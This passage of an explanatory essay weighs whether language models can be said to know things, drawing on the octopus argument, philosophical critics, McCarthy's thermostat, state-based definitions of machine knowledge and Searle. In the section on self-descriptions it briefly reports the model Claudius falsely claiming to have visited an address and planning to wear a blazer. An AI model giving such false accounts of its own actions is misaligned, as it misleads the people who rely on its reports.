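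Her newer argument matters because the 2020 argument doesn't cover the many current systems that take in images, or that write code, run it and read the results. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn some meaning from data that contain more than form. They also imagined a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what any program did when it ran, and argued that nobody should expect it to execute a program correctly. A coding assistant that runs its own program and reads the error message gets the information they left out. A chatbot that accepts photographs can usually pick out the coconut too. Signals from a human eye are also patterns, so the objection that pixels are only more patterns would apply to human sight as well.

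Some additions provide less contact with the world than others. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The higher score shows that the bare model's training is a poor guide to what the whole system can do. But the databases return text, so the score doesn't show that the system has any contact with genes that the octopus would lack.

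Adding cameras or databases to a system doesn't address Bender's point about joint activity, because it doesn't make the system a partner in a conversation. But her point is more convincing about communication than about knowledge, since B would still know where the fresh water was if his cable broke and nobody ever spoke to him again.

### What a knower has to be able to do

In 2024 the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published an exchange about what language models know. Ilker Yildirim, a cognitive scientist, and L. A. Paul, a philosopher, granted that models have "instrumental knowledge", which a system gains by using next-token generation as an instrument. They require only that the system succeed at generating the right tokens in some domain of tasks. A chatbot that reliably answers questions about capital cities would qualify.

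Yildirim and Paul distinguish this from people's "worldly" knowledge, which requires internal models of how things in the world are arranged and affect one another. They think that a system which produces appropriate answers may have inferred the structure of its task, and that this structure may reflect causes in the world. They admit that getting from the first kind of knowledge to the second takes "a leap of faith".

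Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that saying language models know things takes three leaps, each of which leads to an absurd conclusion. They think a knower must have two things and that language models have neither.

Some critics argue that language models can't know anything because they lack agency. "The map does not know the way home", they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. Maps and abacuses aren't ignorant either, because they are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. In the critics' view, the same is true of a language model, which performs our tasks and has none of its own.

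The other requirement is a grasp of what makes a difference to what. Suppose you see coloured lights on a wall: green, yellow, red, then green, yellow, red again. You can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colours and that they would disappear without it. Goddu and colleagues say that no amount of prediction from observations can supply this kind of understanding. They cite evidence from developmental psychology that children get the concept of a cause from their own goal-directed actions and those of others. They also object to Yildirim and Paul's term "instrumental", which psychologists normally use for what an animal learns from the results of its own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food.

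The traffic-light argument works against a learner that sees only the lights. But text also records what happened when people cut the power or changed the bulb, so a model can learn about causes second-hand, as most people learned that the moon causes the tides. Goddu and colleagues could answer that people first acquire the idea of a cause by pushing and pulling things, and only then extend it to the moon. That may well be how children learn, but it doesn't show that there is no other way.

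Goddu and colleagues' definition of "instrumental" also creates a difficulty. When developers reward a model for answers that pass a check, the model produces an output, a result follows, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. This looks a lot like the rat and the lever. To reject the comparison, Goddu and colleagues have to say that the outputs aren't the model's own actions, so their second requirement depends on the first.

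The dispute therefore depends on how much agency a knower needs. In their two-page letter, Goddu and colleagues argue for their answer mainly with the examples of the map and the abacus. A map can't respond to a question about a route that nobody drew on it, but a chatbot often can. A sheepdog is a harder case for both sides, because people bred and trained it for their own purposes, yet it plainly knows where the sheep are. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the dog is a living animal with needs and a stake in what happens. That still leaves open why a system would need a stake in anything to know that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

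### Do the outputs mean anything?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions. If their output is therefore meaningless, a chatbot can't tell anyone the capital of Australia.

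In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example for the first premise, a woman named Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, although it was true on her listeners' interpretation. If so, her intention helped to determine what she said.

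They extend this to words that seem to have only one meaning. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and the same string could belong to any number of possible languages. In Canada "boot" means footwear, while in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. A speaker therefore has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. This needn't involve conscious thought. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal and used the word because of it.

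They support the second premise by describing how a model works. The program that splits text into tokens often produces pieces with no meaning. The letters "bat" get the same numerical code whether the text is about mammals or cricket. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and they see nothing in its vectors that marks them as language. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any intention a model had would be to predict the next one. A random draw also helps choose the output.

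The point about "bat" is a mistake, or at least applies only to the first step. Both senses start with the same vector, but attention then separates the "bat" of baseball from the "bat" in a cave. So the network has distinct internal states that could function as Sita's two concepts do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that these states track only which words go together. But that is a claim about what the states represent, and facts about how the model encodes its input don't establish it.

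Externalists raise a different objection. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe a student, Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel actually proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but her false statement is still about Peano. Perhaps a model can refer to Canberra in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Kripke's point that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark hasn't borrowed the reference. They say a language model can't have even this modest intention, so their reply to Mandelkern and Linzen depends on their second premise.

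Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people can learn so much from chatbots even if the outputs are meaningless. They compare the outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out Sita's sentence. A passer-by would read the trail as English even if she knew how it got there. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker wrote it, and the trail acquires what they call "ersatz" meaning. Readers do the same with chatbots. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer about bats, will assume that "bat" means the animal, because only that reading is relevant and likely to be informative. She can form a true belief this way even though the chatbot hasn't told her anything.

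This explains how a reader gets from marks to a claim, but not why the claims are so often true. A charitable reader can decide which kind of bat an answer is about, but she can't make the program print "Canberra" instead of "Sydney". The program presumably prints "Canberra" because people wrote true sentences about Canberra and training preserved the pattern, which is a much better connection to Australia than the ant has to the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge the further problem that if the outputs aren't assertions, they aren't testimony either, and it is unclear what justifies people in relying on them.

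Their conclusion also affects the second half of the Canberra sentence. A chatbot that prints "Sydney" would not have said anything false, so it would not have lied. But a model could have meaningless outputs and still know something, much as a person can know a fact without being able to express it. To rule that out, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their stronger claim that a model's internal states are only about tokens.

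### Starting from what a chatbot does

Cappelen and Dever think that all these critics start in the wrong place, by taking a theory of meaning or mind and checking whether a language model satisfies it. Cappelen and Dever start instead with what they take to be a plain observation, that if someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that the capital is Paris.

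Cappelen and Dever then add a network of links between mental states. If a system reliably answers many different questions about a subject correctly, it knows something about that subject, and it believes whatever it knows. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They claim only that these links are reasonable inferences, not that they hold necessarily. These inferences lead them to tentatively defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

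Bender and Koller argue that understanding requires grounding in the world, which models lack, so models don't understand. Cappelen and Dever reply that ChatGPT does understand, so if understanding requires grounding, ChatGPT must have it. Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on whether one is more confident that chatbots understand questions or that they lack grounding. Cappelen and Dever think this choice is easy, because hundreds of millions of people have judged from long experience that ChatGPT understands them, while the contrary judgment comes from a few linguists and philosophers reacting to a thought experiment about an octopus.

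The number of users is less impressive than it looks, because they are all reacting to similar products that developers trained to sound like a helpful person. Goddu and colleagues call ChatGPT "a pretend subject engineered by real subjects to seem like a real subject". Freire and colleagues call seeing a mind in sentences "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Cappelen and Dever point out that the impression soon wears off with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but lasts through long conversations with a modern one. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that even a perfectly consistent system might only produce a stronger illusion.

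Cappelen and Dever respond better to particular objections. One is that a language model has no body and doesn't share our world. They focus on Shanahan's version, which requires a believer to update its beliefs in light of evidence. They reply that many dogmatic people don't do this and still have beliefs. This reply is weak, because Shanahan requires the ability to update, which a dogmatic person may have but not use. They also give an example. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had picked one at random. Its confidence that the marble was red was 99.9%, and fell to 0% when they added that the marble was small.

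A critic will say that ChatGPT only received more text and would have answered the same way if there had been no bag. Cappelen and Dever respond that being told something is a way of encountering a fact. Text comes between a chatbot and the world, as eyes and ears do for people. They also deny that a believer needs a second source, such as touch, to check the first, because further testimony can settle doubts about earlier testimony. This is quite plausible for the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which hardly anyone learns by looking, but less so for the marbles, because a person could look in the bag.

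The objection from justification is that a model has no evidence for its answers, so even its true beliefs can't be knowledge. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way is itself evidence for the model. They reject the simpler answer that the training text told the model what it knows, because the model couldn't yet understand English when training began. They compare the inclination to a speaker's sense of grammar. English speakers can tell at once that a garbled string of words is ungrammatical, usually without being able to state the rule, and that feeling is good evidence because long exposure to English produced it. Similarly, they say, a model may "look" to see what the capital of Mongolia is, using a faculty that people don't have.

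The comparison has a limit. English speakers are good judges of English grammar partly because their usage makes the grammar what it is, whereas Canberra is the capital of Australia regardless of what people write. A model's inclination is evidence about Australia only if the writers were mostly right and training preserved what they got right. Both conditions may hold for capital cities, but neither is likely to hold for every subject. Cappelen and Dever allow that models may have justification only in an extended sense.

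Their account also makes the Canberra sentence harder to defend. They suggest, as a rough model, that ChatGPT believes something because it is inclined to say it. If so, a model that is inclined to say "Sydney" believes that the capital is Sydney. Anyone who still claims that it knows the answer is Canberra would have to appeal to what it is inclined to say in most conversations and treat this one as an exception.

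### Two opposite mistakes

Lin, a psychologist, proposes separating functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. He thinks current models show a good deal of the first within limited domains and none of the second. In his view, people who say that models think like humans are wrong to treat fluent text and good performance as evidence of stable beliefs and goals, and people who say that models understand nothing are wrong to treat next-token prediction and the lack of a body as proof that models only shuffle symbols.

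Lin finds the second mistake in the rules of academic publishers. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science state that these systems can't replicate "human creative and critical thinking". Lin would instead ask which tasks are at issue and how reliably a given system performs them.

On this approach, "the model knows that Canberra is the capital" is acceptable as a report that the model can use the fact in a range of tasks, but not as a report of what the model sincerely thinks. Goddu and colleagues would probably accept the distinction but deny that the functional half should be called understanding. Cappelen and Dever would ask why using a fact correctly in every test should fall short of believing it. Lin's distinction makes it easier to say what a test has shown, but it doesn't settle which half "know" describes.

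### A proof that nobody had written

The critics wrote most of these arguments about systems much weaker than those of late 2026. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each point gets a colour, and each linked pair of points has a rule by which the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that it is NP-hard even to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied together from those in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. It follows that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard.

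Aaronson says the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. He also reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

This counts most against explanations like Shardlow and Przybyła's for "Manchester". A model might print "Manchester" because the word often appeared near "oldest train station" in its training text, but no training text contained a proof that nobody had found. It also counts against using the octopus to predict what models can do. The octopus, O, was supposed to fail when A needed something new, and according to Moshkovitz, the construction in this proof was new even to specialists.

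It weakens Bender and Koller's premises much less. Mathematics probably suits a learner that has only form better than any other subject, because the relations between mathematical objects can be written in symbols and checked by a program, without observing anything physical. An AI system could therefore be outstanding at mathematics and still be unable to connect the word "bear" to the animal.

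Goddu and colleagues say that linking "empty tokens" by probability doesn't justify attributing knowledge of a domain, including arithmetic, to a system. That is harder to maintain about a system that devised a new construction for a proof, since devising one seems to require some grasp of which changes would make the argument fail. But this doesn't affect their claim about agency, because they can still say that people wanted the proof and used the system as they would an abacus.

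AlphaEvolve combines a language model with an automatic evaluator that scores the model's proposals. On 67 mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. Lin attributes the novelty in such discoveries to the search and the evaluator as well as to the model. If the Unique Games proof came from a similar arrangement, the whole system deserves the credit, and "the model knew how to prove it" would be inaccurate even for someone who accepts that models can "know" things.

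The proof does little to weaken Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. The proof checker Lean will reject a bad step however charitably anyone reads it, so readers' generosity can't explain why the proof works. But Lean checks only whether symbols follow rules. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about the word "and". A circuit can follow the same pattern of ones and zeros as logical conjunction without expressing that concept, because the pattern fits an electrical panel just as well. They can say that what the proof is about comes from the mathematicians who read it.

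This case most weakens the objection from justification, which is that a model can't know anything because it can't observe the world. Mathematicians don't establish theorems by observation. A proof is the best justification a mathematical claim can have, and here the system produced the proof. No comparable proof exists that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so for that claim a model still depends on what people wrote and on how well training preserved it.

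## Why do engineers say that a thermostat or a database knows things?

Linguists and philosophers ask what a thing must have before it can know anything, but engineers have usually asked how saying that a machine knows something helps the people who use or repair it. The classic answer comes from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) describes a fault in the heating of his own house that made the upstairs rooms too hot. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the rooms were too cold, or the furnace thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, the downstairs controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. All three explanations describe the machinery as if it had a mind, and each would lead a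 plumber to check a different part of the system.

### The thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines we understand completely and most useful for machines we hardly understand. McCarthy starts with a thermostat because nobody needs the word "belief" to understand one, so it is easy to see what the word adds.

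McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold, or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, whether about the heat being on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. It also doesn't have to understand the concept "too cold", since those words belong to our language.

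McCarthy admits that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat has only a modest benefit, and that he chose the example "partly as a provocation" to people who think such talk is sloppy. One benefit is that the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in many different ways. If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, he would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because that could help a person trying to fix the heating.

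Ascribing beliefs is more clearly useful with a computer that many people share. If a user complains that the system won't run his program, an engineer might guess that the system believes he doesn't want to run anything, has just had his turn, or has used up his quota. She can test these guesses without knowing much about how the system works inside. Once she has found the false belief, she needs to read only enough of the program to see how it stores that belief and what caused it.

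McCarthy judges the beliefs we ascribe to a machine together, as a set. A good set contains the obvious consequences of its members, is fairly consistent, and changes sensibly as information comes in. It should also explain the machine's behaviour as doing what it believes will achieve its goals. If the machine makes statements, they should be among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. By that standard, the Canberra sentence needs a further claim about why the model printed "Sydney". A smaller set is better than a larger one that explains no more, so a stone, which does nothing, gets no beliefs.

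McCarthy compares finding such a set to solving a cryptogram. A solver never proves that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. This is a weakness in his main example, the thermostat, because its behavior is so simple that more than one set of beliefs can fit it. McCarthy offers a second reading, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he says it isn't clear which reading is better.

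McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines*, defends including thermostats among the machines that have beliefs by comparing them to zero and one. Mathematicians include both numbers because the number system makes more sense with them, although someone might want it to start at two, since a person who has nothing can't count it and a person who has one thing doesn't need to. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983), a revised draft from the same summer, adds that we would have no reason to talk of belief if thermostats were the only machines, just as numbers would be pointless if zero and one were the only ones.

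The comparison with numbers explains why a theory of belief might cover trivial cases, but it assumes that thermostats and people belong in the same series. You can reach any whole number from zero by repeatedly adding one. Nobody has described a comparable step that leads from a thermostat to a person, and the critics think there isn't one.

McCarthy also rejects some anthropomorphism. He thinks it is silly to shout "This terminal hates me!" and hit the terminal. He approves of human terms when they make something easier to express. One of his examples is the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. Another is a customer who says that a cash machine refuses to pay out because it doesn't yet know about the deposit she made this morning. She has correctly identified the problem, which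 is that the information hasn't arrived.

### Prediction as the test

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, had published similar views in 1971. He describes three "stances" for predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, one works from its parts and the laws they obey. In the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was built for, which is how most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or circuits. In the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act on those beliefs and desires.

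Dennett judges an ascription by how well it predicts behaviour. He also mentions an astrological stance, which is just as distinct from the others, but McCarthy calls it worthless. For a thermostat, the intentional stance predicts nothing that the design stance doesn't. For a chess program, the intentional stance can be the only practical way to guess the next move, since nobody can follow millions of calculations by hand.

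Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, proposed a stricter version. Engineers already describe one computer at several levels, from electrical devices through logic circuits to programs. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) adds a level above the program. At this level, an agent has goals, possible actions and knowledge, and it follows a "principle of rationality", selecting an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Knowledge is then whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle. Newell reads Dennett's stances as dependent on the observer, but thinks the knowledge level exists in the system as much as any other level does.

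One of Newell's examples of everyday knowledge-level talk is asking someone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 why he wrote 5. The Canberra sentence has the same form. In both cases, the answer differs from the one we would predict from the knowledge we ascribe, so something else has to explain the difference.

Newell acknowledges that such predictions often fail. He retells Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a man must open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a woman he would have to marry behind the other. The princess who loves him knows what is behind each door and signals one to him. Even with a full list of what she knows and wants, we can't tell whether she sent him to the tiger or to her rival. Newell concludes that whole ranges of behaviour can be explained only at a lower level.

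He also uses "knowledge" for things that may be false. He says that AI researchers assume all knowledge contains errors, so a philosopher would say that they work only with beliefs.

### What a state guarantees

A more exact definition keeps the requirement that knowledge be true and drops goals altogether. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasts two ideas of what it means for a machine to know a fact. On the usual one, the machine stores the fact as a sentence in a formal language or can derive it from stored sentences. On his alternative, knowledge is a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its surroundings. Computer scientists who study networks of computers use the same idea. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, say that there is no unique "correct" account of what a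 processor knows, and then give the one they find most natural. Slightly simplified, it is:

A machine in state s knows p ⇔ p is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in state s.

Suppose a heater is on exactly when its sensor reads below 19 °C, and the sensor's error is never more than 0.5 °C. In every possible situation in which the heater is on, the room is below 19 + 0.5 = 19.5 °C, so the heater knows that the room is below 19.5 °C. It doesn't know that the room is below 19 °C, because it would also be on if the room were at 19.3 °C and the sensor read 18.9 °C. By the same reasoning, when the heater is off, it knows that the room is at least 18.5 °C.

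This means that what a machine knows depends on which part of it we describe. Suppose the room is at 12 °C. If we describe the heater only as "on", it doesn't know that the room is below 19 °C, because it could also be on at 19.3 °C. If we also count the sensor reading as part of its state, it does know, because a reading of 12 guarantees a temperature of at most 12.5 °C. Halpern and Moses consider several choices, including a processor's complete history and its current state alone, which allows the processor to forget things.

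The result also depends on which situations count as possible. If the sensor could be stuck at 18 °C, the room could be at any temperature while the heater is on, and the "on" state would carry no knowledge of the temperature. An engineer who says that the heater knows the room is below 19.5 °C relies on the sensor's specification.

What a staff database knows can depend on how people maintain it. Suppose someone searches for Maria Lopez and finds no row. If the personnel office adds every new employee before her first day and never deletes a current one, then in every possible situation in which Lopez has no row, she isn't an employee. The database therefore knows that she isn't. But if the office may take up to 30 days to add someone, Lopez might have started yesterday or never have worked there. The missing row then means "unknown", although the database still knows that she hasn't been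 an employee for more than 30 days.

The computer's memory holds the same data in both cases. What the database knows differs only because the office's convention has changed. Halpern and Moses mention a different definition, on which a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears explicitly in its database. On that definition, the database wouldn't know that Lopez isn't an employee under either convention, because no row records that.

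This definition doesn't require an inner life. Halpern and Moses point out that a processor can know something without being "aware" of it or computing anything. Even an object that never changes state knows every fact that is true in all the situations under consideration. So a stone, to which McCarthy would ascribe no beliefs, knows some things by this definition.

*The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) reports using the idea to build machines. A programmer describes the machine's surroundings and the conditions it should track, and a compiler turns the description into a circuit whose states correspond to those conditions. The circuit doesn't need to store sentences or reason with them. The report often says that part of a machine "has the information that" something is true, which serves the same purpose as "knows". The definition therefore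 passes McDermott's renaming test, because the engineering doesn't depend on the word "knows".

Talk of knowledge can still make a problem clearer. Halpern and Moses discuss two generals on opposite hills who will win only if they attack together. Each will attack only if he is sure that the other will, and they communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes attacking at dawn. B receives the message, but A doesn't know that, so B sends a confirmation. B then doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived. Each delivery adds one more level of the form "A knows that B knows", but no number of deliveries is enough for the generals to attack. Two computers on an unreliable network face the same difficulty. Engineers can conclude from the proof that they shouldn't look for a protocol that guarantees a simultaneous decision, and they don't have to think that computers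 have minds to use it.

### The price of the definition

On the state-based definition, a machine knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If p is true in every situation that goes with state s, and q is true wherever p is, then q is true in all those situations. Sometimes this is harmless. In one of Rosenschein and Kaelbling's examples, part of a machine stores a lower limit on the age of a man called Fred. If it stores 20, the machine knows that he is at least 18. If 18-year-olds can vote, it also knows that he can vote, though it may store nothing about voting. Infinitely many other facts follow. The report says this causes no problem, because the machine doesn't have to store those facts separately.

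But mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so by this definition every machine knows all of them. The heater would have known Fermat's Last Theorem centuries before anyone proved it. The definition leaves out the reasoning it takes to find a proof.

Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. Seel (1991), in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, argues that it isn't a problem for machines that only respond to their surroundings. An observer uses the logic to reason about the machine, while the machine "satisfies the logic, but doesn't use it". This is a good reply for heaters, since nobody expects a heater to answer questions about number theory. It doesn't help with a machine that does answer questions, because people expect its knowledge to show up in its answers. Seel expects readers to object that the problem is really about people, and he partly agrees.

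Newell accepts the same consequence as an approximation. It works well for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house or add a column of numbers, but badly for predicting what a student will know after a few minutes with a new set of axioms or whether someone remembers a telephone number she has just looked up.

The other drawback of this standard is that near-certainty doesn't count as knowledge. Suppose that when a smoke alarm sounds, there is a fire 95% of the time and burnt toast the other 5%. Because the alarm can sound without a fire, it doesn't know that there is a fire, any more than an alarm that is right half the time does. The heater met the standard only because its sensor had a strict maximum error. If larger errors were possible but rare, the "on" state would guarantee nothing about the temperature.

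The obvious remedy is to require a high probability instead of certainty, but then pieces of knowledge can't always be combined. Under the certainty requirement, if one part of a machine carries the information that p and another part carries the information that q, the two together carry both. But when p is only probable, new information can make it improbable. The alarm makes a fire 95% likely, for example, but a second sensor that detects a hot toaster may make it unlikely again. Rosenschein and Kaelbling describe this difficulty and report that Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, developed a version in which the designer sets bounds on such probabilities.

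A probability threshold for knowledge also creates a problem with conjunctions. If 95% is enough, a machine could know each of twenty independent facts without knowing that all twenty are true, because the probability that they all are could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Applying the definition to a language model means relaxing both requirements. "In every possible situation" must become "in at least a stated share of situations", because even a good model sometimes wrongly answers a question it usually gets right. "Every consequence" must become "every consequence the model can reach within some limit". Seel lists several limits that logicians have tried. An agent may lack a concept or a rule of inference, run out of steps, or hold two facts in separate contexts and never combine them. The last limit would fit a model that states two facts correctly in different conversations but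 fails a question that requires both.

Someone would also have to decide which situations are possible. The heater's designer knows the sensor's tolerance, but nobody has a comparable specification for a trained network. The choice is especially awkward in the Canberra example, because Canberra was the capital long before language models existed. If Canberra is the capital in every situation considered, then every machine, including the heater, counts as knowing that it is. To get an informative answer, one has to include situations in which Australia chose Sydney instead, and ask whether training would then have produced a different network. It presumably would have, because people would have written different sentences.

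### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three, and Searle said he admired his courage. Searle called the thermostat example his "all-time favourite" among exaggerated claims for computers, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

He objects that a thermostat only behaves *as if* it had beliefs. When a gardener says that a lawn is thirsty, everyone understands that it needs water, but the lawn doesn't feel thirst. Similarly, the position of a switch means "too cold" only to the people who built the thermostat or use it. On this view, engineers can keep talking as they do, as long as they don't treat their words as a discovery about what thermostats are.

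Searle's best-known argument is that even perfect behaviour wouldn't be enough for understanding. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese but memorises rules for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the man produces replies that nobody can tell from those of an intelligent Chinese speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that a computer following a program doesn't understand anything either. McCarthy replies that Searle has confused the hardware (the man) with the process (the set of rules), and that the process does understand Chinese. This shows that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the process understands, but people who share Searle's intuition will find it no easier to believe that rules understand Chinese.

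McCarthy also compares machines with animals. People use mental verbs for animals without assuming a human mind. Someone who says that the dog wants to go out isn't claiming that the dog can form the thought "I want to go out", but she means more than a report of what the dog did or a description of its nerves. The comparison doesn't answer Searle, who can say that the dog really does want something and the thermostat doesn't.

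Engineers can use the state-based definition without answering Searle. The heater's "on" state corresponds to a room below 19.5 °C whether or not the heater has a mind, and the two generals can't coordinate even if all talk of what a processor knows is "as if". But an engineer who defends the word "know" this way gives up any claim that the heater knows things as a person does.

This raises the worry that a word that applies to thermostats conveys very little. Searle argued in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that doesn't distinguish them has failed. McCarthy's answer is that an ascription has to distinguish the machine's present state from other states it might be in. Saying that a thermostat has beliefs conveys almost nothing, but saying that it believes the room is too cold rules out two of its three possible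 states and predicts that it will send a signal to the furnace.

This answer only helps someone who wants to know what state a machine is in, not what kind of thing it is. If someone defends "the model knows that Canberra is the capital" by pointing out that thermostats know things too, they can't then use the sentence as evidence that the model understands anything about Australia.

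## Does the thermostat defence cover language models?

People who defend "The model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia" often point to thermostats and databases. They argue that mental verbs do no harm when people apply them to simple artifacts, and that language models are artifacts too, so the verbs do no harm there either. This is a parity argument, because its defenders want old and new machines to be treated the same way.

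The argument isn't valid as it stands, because its first step is about simple artifacts and its second is about artifacts in general. Dropping "simple" from the first step wouldn't help, since nobody has shown that such talk is harmless for every artifact people might build. A defender has to explain what makes it harmless for a thermostat and then show that language models share that feature.

### Why nobody tells a mail server to try harder

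Shanahan argues that such talk is usually harmless because nobody takes it literally. People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, that a phone thinks it's in the car park, or that the mail server won't talk to the network. These phrases are shorthand for complicated processes whose details the speaker doesn't know or care about. Nobody asks the watch to get it right next time or tells the mail server to try harder. Even people who have never heard of Dennett's intentional stance understand that they are using a turn of phrase.

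Shanahan would tolerate the same shorthand for language models if everyone understood it as shorthand, but he thinks their abilities are so convincing that "such licence can no longer safely be applied". Researchers had found that a model does better on reasoning problems if the prompt tells it to "think step by step". Telling a mail server to try harder would do nothing, but a user who sees a similar instruction work on a language model might well conclude that the model was careless the first time.

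Users treat chatbots differently from watches and thermostats. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), they ask chatbots for advice, joke with them and confide in them, and some fall in love with them. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, recalls the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who announced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was conscious and sought legal representation for it. But these cases don't show that the verb "know" misled these users. LaMDA had produced sentences about its own "inner thoughts", and a user who reads such sentences can form a false belief even if engineers describe the model carefully.

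The first step of the parity argument is also less secure than Shanahan assumes. Capraro (2026) notes in *LLMorphism* that research from 2000 had already found that people apply social rules to computers they know are artificial. Still, being polite to a desktop computer does little harm and doesn't require a false belief about it. Macrine (2026) similarly observes in *The Embodied Hijack* that people go on describing current systems as knowing and wanting things even when they know the systems have no inner life. That helps the defenders, because someone who says "it knows" may not believe there is a mind inside. But Ibrahim and Cheng describe anthropomorphism as automatic and unconscious, even among technical experts, so a speaker who sincerely says "I only meant it as shorthand" may still reason as if it were more than that.

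Shanahan's tolerance also depends on what the model is said to know. He accepts Alice's casual remark that the imaginary chatbot BOT knew that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but not the claim that BOT knew a person was asking. McCarthy similarly ascribed to his thermostat beliefs about the room but none about Waterloo. So even for simple machines, the defence covers only particular ascriptions that explain something. A user who says "it knows the capital of Australia" needs a separate argument for saying "it knows I'm upset".

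### The machine that says "I know"

Unlike a thermostat, a chatbot will readily print "I know that Canberra is the capital of Australia." When a person says something like this, it is evidence of what they know or believe. In Shevlin's example, if a friend says she believes it will rain tomorrow, you have a strong reason to think she does, unless you suspect her of lying.

Shevlin doubts that the same inference works for models. Human writing is full of talk about beliefs and feelings, so a network trained on it will produce such talk whether or not it has any itself. Some of its claims are plainly false. Anthropic had a copy of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in the company's offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would wear "a blue blazer and a red tie" to deliver goods to customers.

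This makes a model's "I know" weak evidence that it knows something, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't. If a model printed "I know" mostly before correct answers and "I think" before doubtful ones, a listener could treat "I know" as a sign of reliability. Someone would have to check for that pattern in each system.

Self-descriptions also make it harder to keep treating mental verbs as shorthand. An engineer can stop saying that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold when the phrase becomes unhelpful, but a chatbot uses such phrases about itself. Shevlin calls systems "anthropomimetic" when their design reliably leads people to treat them as human. He says that users of companion apps such as Replika would have to keep suppressing the reactions that the apps' makers want to trigger. He suggests that developers should stop models from claiming states that they plausibly lack. Under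 that rule, a chatbot might be allowed to say that it believes Canberra is Australia's capital, but not that its feet hurt.

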